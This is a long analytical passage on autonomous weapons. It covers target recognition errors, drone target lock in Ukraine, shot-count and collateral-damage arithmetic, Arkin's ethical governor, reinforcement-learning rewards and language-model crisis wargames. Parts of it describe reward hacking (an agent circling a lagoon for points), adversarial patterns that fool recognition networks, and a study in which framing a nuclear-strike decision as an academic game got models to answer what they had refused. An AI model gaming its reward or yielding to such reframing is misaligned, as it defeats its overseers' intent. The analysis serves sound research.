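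More varied pictures would help, but militaries have few of them. An army can rarely photograph an enemy's newest vehicles from above in every season, and it may keep its pictures secret. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, examine a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose recognition algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that these frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles with people inside. Running time is a rough measure, as they partly concede by noting that the developers probably chose the frames with care. Successive frames of one video are nearly identical, so 800,000 well-chosen stills could be far more varied than ten hours of film. But the number of frames alone isn't enough to tell whether they include, for example, a civilian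 tractor in snow.

The war in Ukraine has made much larger collections possible. Enabled Intelligence, an American company, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its training library, according to the Ukrainian news report *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026). The company's chief executive stresses that the footage is real, not simulated. It covers varied weather and terrain, but it shows the vehicles and landscape of only one war. A network trained on it could face a new distribution shift in a desert or a tropical port.

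Developers also fill gaps with synthetic images rendered from 3D models, which can show a vehicle they have never photographed in any light and from any angle. However, rendered mud and engine heat differ from the real thing in ways that a network may detect even if people don't. Trumbull writes in an article for the Lieber Institute that a weapon trained on synthetic data may perform "slightly differently" in a new environment. "Slightly" seems optimistic as a general rule, given what happened with ordinary photographs. Drawing on experience with self-driving cars, Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that real-world testing is essential for finding latent failure modes (faults that stay hidden until particular conditions bring them out), and that relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights.

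An enemy has reason to cause distribution shift on purpose. Armies have long used dummy tanks and camouflage to deceive human observers. Against networks, they can also use adversarial patterns, which are markings designed to raise or lower a network's score while a person still sees the same object. These patterns are possible because a network's rule for recognizing objects differs from a person's, and mathematical proofs can rule them out only for narrowly defined changes to an image. Weiss told C4ISRNET that the SPICE-250's recognition software must be updated faster than enemies can change their appearance.

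Such updates can also shift the risk toward civilians. If soldiers start to travel in civilian vans, the attacker's developers may retrain the network to match vans. It will then find more of the soldiers, but it will also match more vans driven by civilians, such as plumbers, so a false engagement rate measured before the update no longer applies.

### Recognition on drones in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine often describe drones as autonomous even when a person has chosen the target. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of a Business Insider article, explains the common arrangement, called target lock. An operator marks a target on the video feed, and the software then follows that patch of the image and steers toward it, even if jamming cuts the link. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone, needs this partly because steep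 dives can break its connection to a Starlink satellite.

Target lock leaves the choice of target with the operator, so it does not make a drone an autonomous weapon in this report's sense. Some uncertainty remains, because after the link fails the lock could slip from one truck to another with nobody watching. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, dates the large-scale use of target lock to 2025 on small quadcopters and 2026 on mid-range drones. Russia has similar projects. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik in May 2025. The developers say it strikes on its own after operators have determined the target.

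The most quoted performance figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, which states that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems. The figures appear to be the interviewees' estimates rather than trial results. The baseline is also uncertain. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50 percent. Against that baseline, a rate of 70–80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times higher, compared with the three to four times that CSIS reports.

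These figures count drones that reached their targets. They measure how well the software works despite jamming and unskilled pilots, and a drone that flew into the wrong truck might well count as a success. CSIS adds that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point. The same caution applies to the Hornet's reported success rate of over 80 percent, which Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* traces to a Russian Telegram channel.

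CSIS reports that software can recognize a target from about 1 km away on average in combat and from up to 2 km in the best conditions, compared with 300 meters earlier. A longer distance gives the drone more time to steer, but it does not show how often the software misidentifies targets. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. Quick retraining makes it easier to keep up with a changing enemy, but someone has to measure the errors of each new version. CSIS also reports that the software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, and that it needs a constant supply of new real-world data to stay accurate.

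A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, was less enthusiastic than its makers. He told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. Ukraine's defense ministry sounds more confident in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike* (2026), saying that onboard software analyzes live video to identify military equipment during the final approach. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says such software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does. Another expert in the article warns that an error during a long autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

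Reported cases of a drone choosing its own target are much rarer. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* relays one account that Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who supplied the technology, gave to New Scientist. In his account, a Ukrainian unit near Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters around mid-2024 that flew 3 to 5 km and then switched to a "Terminator mode". The drones had no video link and were to attack anything they saw in the area. Human-piloted drones sent to look afterward found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. Nobody recorded the attacks, Kokhanovskyi had not supervised the test himself, and people inferred afterward that the drones had done the killing. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the episode as unconfirmed. Even if it happened as described, inspecting the victims could not show what the drones had overlooked or why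 they had picked these targets.

In the other case, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said that operators had sent the drone to that station and that it selected a target by itself only on the last stretch of its flight. The developers had reportedly trained it to recognize propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of its target. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, therefore overstates the drone's autonomy, since people had chosen the location.

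On this account, a steering failure caused the deaths, so they are not evidence that the software mistook another object for a propane tank. Better recognition would not have made the attack harmless, because a drone that found the tanks flawlessly would still have detonated at a gas station in a city. Researchers also found unencrypted data on a recovered module, including code that listed the categories of objects the drone was to recognize and attack. This list shows what the developers wanted the drone to hit. Investigators would have to run the network on many more images to learn which other objects it would match to those categories.

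### The comparison with human error

Defenders of these weapons point out that people misidentify targets too, as the friendly fire in Iraq in 2003 showed. Soldiers are often tired and frightened. If a network mistook fewer civilians for soldiers than people do under the same conditions, requiring people to identify the targets would lead to more deaths.

To compare people with recognition networks, researchers would have to show both the same scenes, with a realistic mix of military and civilian objects, and give both the option of not attacking. They would count errors separately for each kind of object, since a missed tank and an attack on a bus are different failures. Using only photographs would be unfair to the people, because an operator may know from the radio that refugees are on the road, and can wait or ask someone. Researchers should therefore compare complete arrangements, such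 as an operator using a video link with a drone flying alone, and include operators who use recognition software, as many already do.

An average error rate would also not show how mistakes cluster. A thousand drones with the same weights will tend to make the same mistake about the same model of bus until someone notices and retrains the network. The same number of soldiers will make many different mistakes, and one who has hit a bus can warn the others. Two forces with equal error rates could therefore do very different amounts of harm on a given day.

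It also matters what a drone's strike is compared with. Armed forces want onboard recognition largely for places where jamming or distance prevents an operator from seeing the target. In such places, the realistic alternative may be a shell fired at a map reference, which could be worse for civilians, or no attack, which would leave both the bus and the tank unharmed.

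## How the level of force is calculated

A drone that has correctly recognized an armored vehicle can still use too much or too little force against it. The level of force depends on the munition, the fuse setting, the aimpoint, the number of shots and any repeat strikes. If there are several targets, it also depends on how the attacker divides the weapons among them.

### What the hardware fixes and what software can vary

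A one-way drone requires little calculation of force. The Harpy and the SPICE-250 each carry one warhead, so the user knows the munition and the number of shots before launch. But the fuse and the angle of approach still change the weapon's effects, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction on forecasting harm to civilians. If a bomb explodes underground, the ground absorbs most of the fragments, although the explosion throws debris from the crater. If it explodes in the air, the blast damages nearby buildings less, but people outdoors are in more danger. Most of the lethal fragments and debris fly forward along the line of flight. Software that controlled only the fuse and the angle of approach could therefore change who is at risk from the same warhead.

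The level of force can vary much more when an aircraft carries several munitions, and armed forces already use software for much of the calculation. Planners use it for weaponeering, or choosing the type and number of weapons and how to deliver them. Israel's military, the IDF, told the Guardian that onboard aircraft systems calculate the release point for its unguided bombs. In both cases a person still orders the strike.

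Autonomous weapons now in use adjust force mostly by varying the number of shots. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends American warships, can fire at an incoming missile, assess the result, and then fire again or turn to the next missile. It can do this without an order because a crew would be too slow. None of the fielded weapons described so far chooses by itself between munitions of different sizes.

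### The number of shots

The usual starting point is the kill probability *p*, the chance that one shot destroys or disables its target. A single shot fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the shots are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A commander might require a 95 percent chance of success. If each missile has a kill probability of 0.7, two missiles give a 91 percent chance and three give 97.3 percent, so the software would fire three. If the kill probability is 0.4, it would fire six, because five give only 92.2 percent and six give 95.3 percent. If the true value is 0.7 but the software uses 0.4, it fires twice as many missiles as it needs. If the true value is 0.4 but the software uses 0.7, it fires three missiles, which have a 78 percent chance of success.

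| Required chance of success | Shots at *p* = 0.7 | Shots at *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 5 |
| 95% | 3 | 6 |
| 99% | 4 | 10 |

Small errors in the kill probability can also change the number of missiles fired, because that number must be whole. If the required chance of destroying the target is 95 percent, a kill probability of 0.64 per missile calls for three shots and 0.63 calls for four. Few test programs could measure so small a difference. The kill probability also depends on the range, the target's armor and whatever the target does to escape, so an enemy can lower it by adding armor without the attacker knowing.

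A more serious problem is that shots at the same target often fail for the same reason. Suppose that one target in five has armor that the missile can't penetrate, and that each missile has a kill probability of 0.875 against the rest. A test against a representative mix of targets would still give an average of 0.7. Three missiles would then succeed about 80 percent of the time, rather than the 97 percent expected if shots were independent, and further missiles would add almost nothing. Software that kept firing until the target was destroyed would use up its missiles on the armored targets.

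### Firing, looking and firing again

A system can fire up to three missiles one at a time, checking the result after each and firing again only if the target is intact. If each missile has a 70 percent chance of success (*p* = 0.7), the system needs the second missile 30 percent of the time and the third 9 percent of the time, so it fires 1.39 missiles on average. The overall chance of success is 97.3 percent, the same as when it fires all three at once.

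Checking the result of each shot also limits the effect of a bad estimate of *p*. If the software wrongly uses 0.4 and sets its maximum at six, a system that fires everything at once uses all six missiles. One that checks after each shot uses 1.43 on average, because it stops at the first hit. However, an incoming missile may arrive before the defender can assess the first shot and fire another, which is why defenders sometimes fire several interceptors together.

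The saving in shots depends on reading the result correctly. Suppose the sensor misreads a destroyed target as intact 20 percent of the time, independently at each look. With a maximum of three shots, the chance of a second is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, and the chance of a third is 0.16. The average rises by 0.21 shots to 1.60, and the extra shots all go into targets that the system has already destroyed, roughly one wasted shot in every five engagements. When those shots land, survivors may be climbing out and other people may be running to help them. If a wreck misread once is also misread at the next check, the average is 1.71.

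The opposite mistake is to stop firing too early. If the sensor read an intact target as destroyed 10 percent of the time and made no other errors, the chance of success would fall to 94 percent, just below the requirement. An engineer could compensate by lowering the threshold for a second shot, but the weapon would then strike more wrecks.

Even when the sensor makes no mistakes, the user knows at activation only the maximum number of missiles the system could fire. At *p* = 0.7, the system will fire one missile in 70 percent of engagements, two in 21 percent and three in 9 percent.

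A common method for allocating missiles among several targets is for software to give each missile to the target where it adds the most expected value, based on a value set for each target. Suppose an aircraft has three missiles, each with a kill probability of 0.7, and finds a rocket launcher and a tank. If someone has set the tank's value at 1 and the launcher's at 10, the best plan sends two missiles at the launcher and one at the tank. If the launcher's value is 12, all three go to the launcher, because the third missile adds 0.063 × 12, or 0.76, there and only 0.7 at the tank. If someone enters 12 instead of 10, the people near the tank are therefore out of danger and the people near the launcher face a third explosion.

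### Collateral damage estimates

None of these formulas includes the people nearby. American planners account for them with a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of a strike's harm to civilians and civilian objects. The 2015 instruction for these estimates is public, but Defense Daily reports that the later edition is classified, so current procedures may differ in detail.

The analysts begin with a radius for each weapon, taken from tables based on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. The radius covers the reach of the warhead's main effects and two errors: how far the weapon may land from its aimpoint, and how far the target's recorded position may be from its true one. The tables combine the errors by adding their squares and taking the square root. If 90 percent of bombs land within 6 meters of the aimpoint, and 90 percent of recorded positions are within 8 meters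 of the true one, the combined error is 10 meters.

The analysts draw this radius around the target and look for civilian buildings and other protected objects inside it. If there are none, they rate the estimate "low" and stop. Otherwise they go to the next of five levels, where the estimates are more refined and the restrictions on the weapon tighter. On the first three levels, the radius is the distance beyond which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent risk of serious wounds. On the fourth, the fuse must detonate the warhead inside the target building or underground, and the limit becomes less than 1 percent structural damage to neighboring buildings. At this level, the planners assume that civilians are indoors.

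On the fifth level, they estimate how many people the strike will kill or injure. Their inputs include population densities for different kinds of buildings and casualty factors for different kinds of munitions. They compare the estimate with a casualty cutoff set in the rules of engagement. Under the 2015 instruction, a strike above the cutoff counted as sensitive and went through a special approval process. The Secretary of Defense or the President could set the cutoff, and regional commanders could set it if neither had.

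Approval rules can change during a war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that, in the campaign against ISIS, the power to accept a risk of civilian casualties moved from the head of U.S. Central Command to the task force commander or his deputy. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, argued that setting such a number forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process was rigorous without one. Both could be right, since commanders with a rigorous estimate must still decide how much harm to accept.

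The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the forecast does not cover weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions from fuel or stored ammunition, or people whose presence nobody could predict, such as passing drivers or pedestrians. The tables are for rolling terrain and soft soil, and fragments can travel much farther over flat, open ground. The instruction requires no estimate for tank guns or for aircraft cannon of up to 105 mm, although the law of war still applies to them.

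According to a footnote, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. If a school bus is mistaken for an armored vehicle, the collateral damage estimate omits the children inside, however accurately analysts calculated the blast.

For a loitering weapon, analysts cannot take even the first step, because there is no chosen target to draw the radius around. The instruction's advice on moving targets offers a partial solution. Analysts may draw the radius around each building near the expected route, and the estimate is low as long as the target is outside all of those circles when the weapon detonates. Planners could do the same for every known building in a drone's search area before launch, but not for passing cars.

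### Reported civilian-harm limits in Gaza

A casualty limit is a single number, and a military can change it without visibly altering the weapon. The best-known reported example involves Lavender, a targeting aid that Israel's military is said to have used in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender uses machine learning to score how likely residents of Gaza are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person could become a target. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and people ordered the strikes.

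+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on sources in Israeli intelligence, reported that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, and more than 100 for some commanders. It said the army had previously accepted no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. Fortune (2024) repeated these claims from the same investigation without independently confirming them. The NZ Herald reports that the ratio the military accepted changed between the 2014 war and the later one.

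The IDF denies much of this. It said it uses no artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives, and that the system in question is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said it assesses expected civilian harm and military advantage for each target rather than by category, which contradicts the report of a standing allowance.

The first denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation described by Human Rights Watch. In it, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, spoke of a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The presentation does not address the casualty limits, for which the public evidence is mainly anonymous officers' accounts and the military's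 denials. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

If the reports are accurate, the number of civilian deaths permitted depended on two adjustable settings, the score threshold and the casualty limit for each target. Lowering the threshold adds people to the list, and the limit applies to each of them. If a lower threshold added 100 junior operatives, an unchanged limit of 15 per person would in theory permit up to 1,500 more civilian deaths.

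Any such limit also depends on an accurate count of civilians. The NZ Herald reports that Israeli software estimates how many are present from sources such as drone images and phone signals. Human Rights Watch points out that power cuts and damage to the phone network made phone data from Gaza less reliable. Suppose 30 people are sheltering in a building and half of their phones are dead. An estimate based on phones might count only 15 people, and a limit of 15 would then allow the strike. Human Rights Watch also found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, but it could not confirm what the military used them for.

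### Arkin's algorithm for choosing force

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed putting a harm limit inside the weapon. With two colleagues, he built a simulated version of what he calls an ethical governor, a component that checks each lethal action before the weapon carries it out. The governor first tests whether the system has identified the target with enough certainty, then whether any prohibition applies, such as the one on attacking hospitals, and then whether the rules of engagement require an attack. If the action passes, an algorithm chooses the force:

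1. Start with the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. Go through every release position from which that weapon would succeed, and discard those that violate a prohibition.
3. For each remaining position, estimate the damage to buildings and the casualties, and keep the position with the lowest total.
4. If that total is acceptable given the military necessity of the target, use this weapon from this position.
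5. If not, or if no position remains, repeat the search with the next, less effective weapon. If no weapons are left, do not attack.

A table sets how much collateral damage the weapon may cause at each level of military necessity, from 1 to 5. The weapon may cause none at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical.

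The team tested the governor on a simulated drone with Hellfire missiles and 500-pound guided bombs. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as protected cultural sites. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The algorithm found a position where the drone could release a bomb and spare both buildings. The people in the taxi might still die, which the table allowed at level 2.

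The algorithm could help reduce uncertainty because a user can read its rules and table before launch and test them on sample scenes, which is much harder when a trained agent chooses the force. The algorithm can also decline to attack. But it relies on accurate target recognition, which Arkin's team acknowledged as a major assumption, and it counts only the people whom the sensors or mission data reveal.

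The order of the search is another weakness, because the algorithm accepts the first weapon within the limit without checking whether a smaller one would do less harm. In the team's invented data, the bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire has a 20 percent chance and endangers civilians within 20 feet. By the shot formula, the drone's four Hellfires would together have about a 59 percent chance if the shots were independent. With a taxi nearby, a commander might reasonably choose either the Hellfires or the bomb, but the algorithm stops at the bomb without comparing them. The law requires attackers to minimize incidental harm as far as feasible, as well as keep it from being excessive, so an attack within Arkin's limit could still break the law.

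### Who supplies the value of military advantage

Arkin's algorithm relies on someone to enter a target's military necessity beforehand, and the outcome can depend heavily on that entry. If the hypothetical convoy had been at level 1, the table would have ruled out any strike expected to harm the taxi's occupants. The designers describe the necessity of these targets as "relatively low" in one passage and "moderate" in another, so two officers could easily differ by a level when rating a real convoy.

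The five levels have no unit. Level 4 is higher than level 2 but not necessarily twice as high, so the table can only match ranks of necessity to ranks of damage. The damage total has a similar problem, because adding wrecked buildings to casualties requires weighting one against the other, and Arkin's team gave no principled way to set the weights.

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write proportionality as a fraction. They divide the expected incidental harm by the military advantage and treat the attack as lawful if the result does not exceed a threshold. Unlike Arkin, they add a separate test that compares the options and picks the one with the least harm per unit of advantage. But both harm and advantage must be given as numbers. If harm is measured in expected deaths and advantage in points, the threshold is in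 deaths per point. A threshold of 0.2 would permit two expected civilian deaths in an attack on a tank worth 10 points. If a new staff officer scored the same tank at 20 in the same circumstances, it would permit four.

Kwik and colleagues concede that both quantities are "complex to quantify", and they do not say how engineers would build the parts that measure them. They aim to show how the legal tests fit together. In their scheme, the advantage depends on goals that higher commanders set for the operation. A tank that blocks the only bridge on the morning of a crossing is worth far more than the same tank a day later. A drone that circles for hours would still be using a value someone entered before takeoff.

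Planners can avoid the problem of the missing unit by setting a ceiling directly in civilian casualties, as the American cutoff value did. People can at least count casualties, and a user would know the ceiling when activating the weapon. But a fixed ceiling treats every target below it alike, while proportionality depends on whether the harm is excessive for the particular attack. A ceiling of 15 could allow a strike expected to kill 14 people to destroy one truck. A ceiling of zero would prevent that strike but also rule out some attacks that the law would allow, which may be acceptable for a weapon that nobody is supervising.

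Lawyers disagree about how much of the judgment software could take over. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, found that states seem to agree that autonomous functions may support and even carry out parts of these assessments. But experts at their workshop argued that some rules require judgments that depend on context and cannot be translated into technical indicators. If that is true of proportionality, choosing better numbers would not be enough to make it a checkable requirement.

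In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that acceptable measures of ethical concerns such as civilian harm already exist, and ask how software should weigh them while simulating many possible operations. They give more weight to measures that vary more. In their example, if casualties stay high in every scenario, they contribute less to the decision and should receive less weight. This makes some sense for comparing options, since a measure that never changes can't help choose between them. As a guide to whether to attack at all, it would be perverse, because deaths would count least where every option kills many people. Akay and colleagues have a human approve the measures beforehand and choose the final course of action from a shortlist, but an autonomous weapon that has already taken off has no commander to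 make that final choice.

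## Learned policies that choose both target and force

A learned policy is a rule, produced by training, for choosing actions, and it can choose the target and the munition in a single step. Anyone with access to Arkin's algorithm can look up in a table how much collateral damage it allows at each level of military necessity. A learned policy has no such table, so a user who wants to know why it tends to choose a large bomb has to look at how engineers trained it.

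### Reinforcement learning

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. Engineers build a simulation and place an agent in it, which is the software they want to train. For an aircraft with several munitions, training would run roughly like this:

1. The simulation presents a situation, such as the positions of detected objects, their recognition scores and the munitions left.
2. The agent's neural network gives every available action a probability. With five objects and three types of munition there are 15 possible attacks, and the agent can also wait.
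3. The software draws an action according to those probabilities, and the simulation works out the result.
4. A formula converts the result into a number, the reward.
5. After many attempts, an optimization program adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.

The agent starts by acting almost at random and, over perhaps millions of attempts, shifts toward the actions that earned the most reward. Engineers would then normally freeze the weights before deployment.

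An action may pay off much later, so engineers usually add up all the rewards that follow it and count distant ones less. With a discount factor γ, the total is

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95. A command vehicle worth 10 that takes 20 steps to reach counts for 3.6, while a truck worth 5 that takes five steps counts for 3.9, so training favors the truck. Engineers often choose γ to keep training stable and may not think of it as a targeting decision, but here it determines which vehicle the aircraft attacks.

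### Why the reward is only a stand-in

A commander may want to keep an enemy column from reaching a bridge, avoid needless harm, and leave the road usable the next day. Engineers build the reward from things a simulation can count, such as destroyed vehicles, munitions spent and simulated casualties, and anything they leave out has no effect on the policy's score. If the reward gives points for every hit on a tank and the simulation contains no rescuers, a policy that keeps hitting burning wrecks will score well. Researchers call this problem reward misspecification.

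In 2016, OpenAI researchers described a harmless case involving an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

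Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem within a minute. A targeting policy might have a similar flaw that appears only in a rare situation, such as two tanks parked beside a fuel depot. Engineers would find the flaw only by testing the policy in that situation, and if the policy was earning a high reward, they would have no reason to look for it.

### A price on civilian harm

Engineers can put civilian harm into the reward by subtracting it:

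reward = target value − λ × civilian harm

λ is the amount subtracted from an option's value for each unit of harm it causes. Suppose a large munition has a value of 9 and causes 2 units of harm, while a small one has a value of 6 and causes 0.5. The large munition scores 9 − 2λ and the small one 6 − 0.5λ, so the large one scores higher only when λ is below 2. The last row of the table shows the result if the system estimates the large munition's harm as 1 instead of 2.

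| Munition | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, harm 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Small, harm 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Large, harm wrongly estimated as 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

At λ = 4, the small munition should score 4 and the large one 1, but with the wrong estimate the large one appears to score 5. Any estimate below 1.25 would make the large munition appear better. Engineers could guard against this particular error by setting λ above 6. But if they set it above 12, even the small munition would score less than zero, the score for not attacking, so the system would never fire at this target.

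If a programmer had written this formula into the weapon, an officer could change λ before launch and see the effect. In reinforcement learning, λ appears only in the training reward, so the finished network contains no λ to read or adjust. Changing it means training a new policy. The harm figures in the reward come from the simulation's collateral damage estimate, so the network can also learn any error in that estimate.

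Choosing the option that looks best makes such errors worse. Suppose six release options would each cause harm of 2, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, independently of the others. The estimates are correct on average, but a system that picks the option with the lowest estimate will pick one rated 1 in 91 percent of cases. In those cases, the estimate is half the actual harm.

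In an example from Akay and colleagues, the outcome depends on the weights in much the same way. They score two scenarios for a simulated autonomous weapon on force protection, which stands for the military advantage of engaging, and on proportionality. The first scenario averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. The first ranks higher as a place to use the weapon whenever force protection gets more than about 46 percent of the weight. One of their formulas gives force protection 54 percent and so ranks the first scenario higher, while another gives it 7 percent and ranks the second higher.

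The formula behind the 7 percent gives more weight to whichever measure departs further from the expert's prior expectations, and both departures were small, so the figure does not mean that an expert considered force protection unimportant. Akay and colleagues add that an autonomous system could derive such weights by itself before deciding whether to fire. The user would then activate the system without knowing how much weight it would give to civilian harm, because no person would have set that weight.

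### Language models in simulated crises

Most public experiments on software that chooses both an opponent and a level of force use language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train these models to predict text, then usually apply reinforcement learning, with a reward based on which answers human raters prefer. Researchers have put the models in charge of imaginary countries and recorded what they do.

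*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight countries interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. In each game, one model played all eight countries. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack, as well as send messages. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained on human preferences. They ran ten games for each model from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

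Scores for each action ranged from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model showed statistically significant de-escalation over the games, and scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 ordered about one nuclear attack per neutral game, and GPT-4-Base about 20.

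The average scores are a poor guide to the worst outcomes. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 but took no violent actions. Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.4, so a buyer comparing the averages would have picked it, even though it ordered violent attacks and, occasionally, nuclear ones.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested whether a model gives the same advice twice. They described a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan to five models and asked each to advise the president in its own words. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times per model. Their inconsistency score runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a check on ordinary questions, swapping in synonyms gave a score of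 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated 0.25 as the point where the meaning differs.

All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and GPT-4's varied most. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, one was to withdraw a damaged destroyer for repairs and send no more troops for now. The other was to spend $200 million on automated defense systems and allow crews to use flares and sound cannons.

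Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. But even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely word, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning still changed the advice. Removing the randomness therefore makes a model repeatable only for identical inputs, and a weapon in the field will almost never receive the same input twice.

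These results are out of date because developers have replaced all the models involved. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested more recent models, namely OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

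At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than nuclear posturing, and it lost every time. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne suspects that training on human preferences taught it a restraint that gives way under pressure, though he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data.

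The rules of Payne's game probably account for part of the escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Conceding loses territory, so a model that never concedes may just be playing to win. The deadlines also came with different stories, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

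In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) also had AI players act out a crisis, this one between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from. Judging by Payne's scoring rule, one possible source is the objective that people give a model, which could matter as much as which model they use.

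*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers framed the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models they tested answered. A refusal in a chat window is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave inside other software.

### What a text game shows about a weapon

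A policy that steers a drone receives numbers from sensors, not a story about a declining superpower, and it may have a dozen possible actions, none of them diplomatic. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and these experiments are a good example. The 95 percent figure is not an estimate of how often an autonomous weapon would use too much force.

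The games can still help engineers decide what to test for. Something like Payne's deadline effect could plausibly occur in a drone. A policy trained in simulations that end when the fuel runs out may get no reward for munitions it brings home, so it could become less selective in its last minutes. Engineers can check for that directly. Since rewording had an effect in the games, they could also give a policy slightly altered versions of the same scene to see whether it changes the target or the munition.

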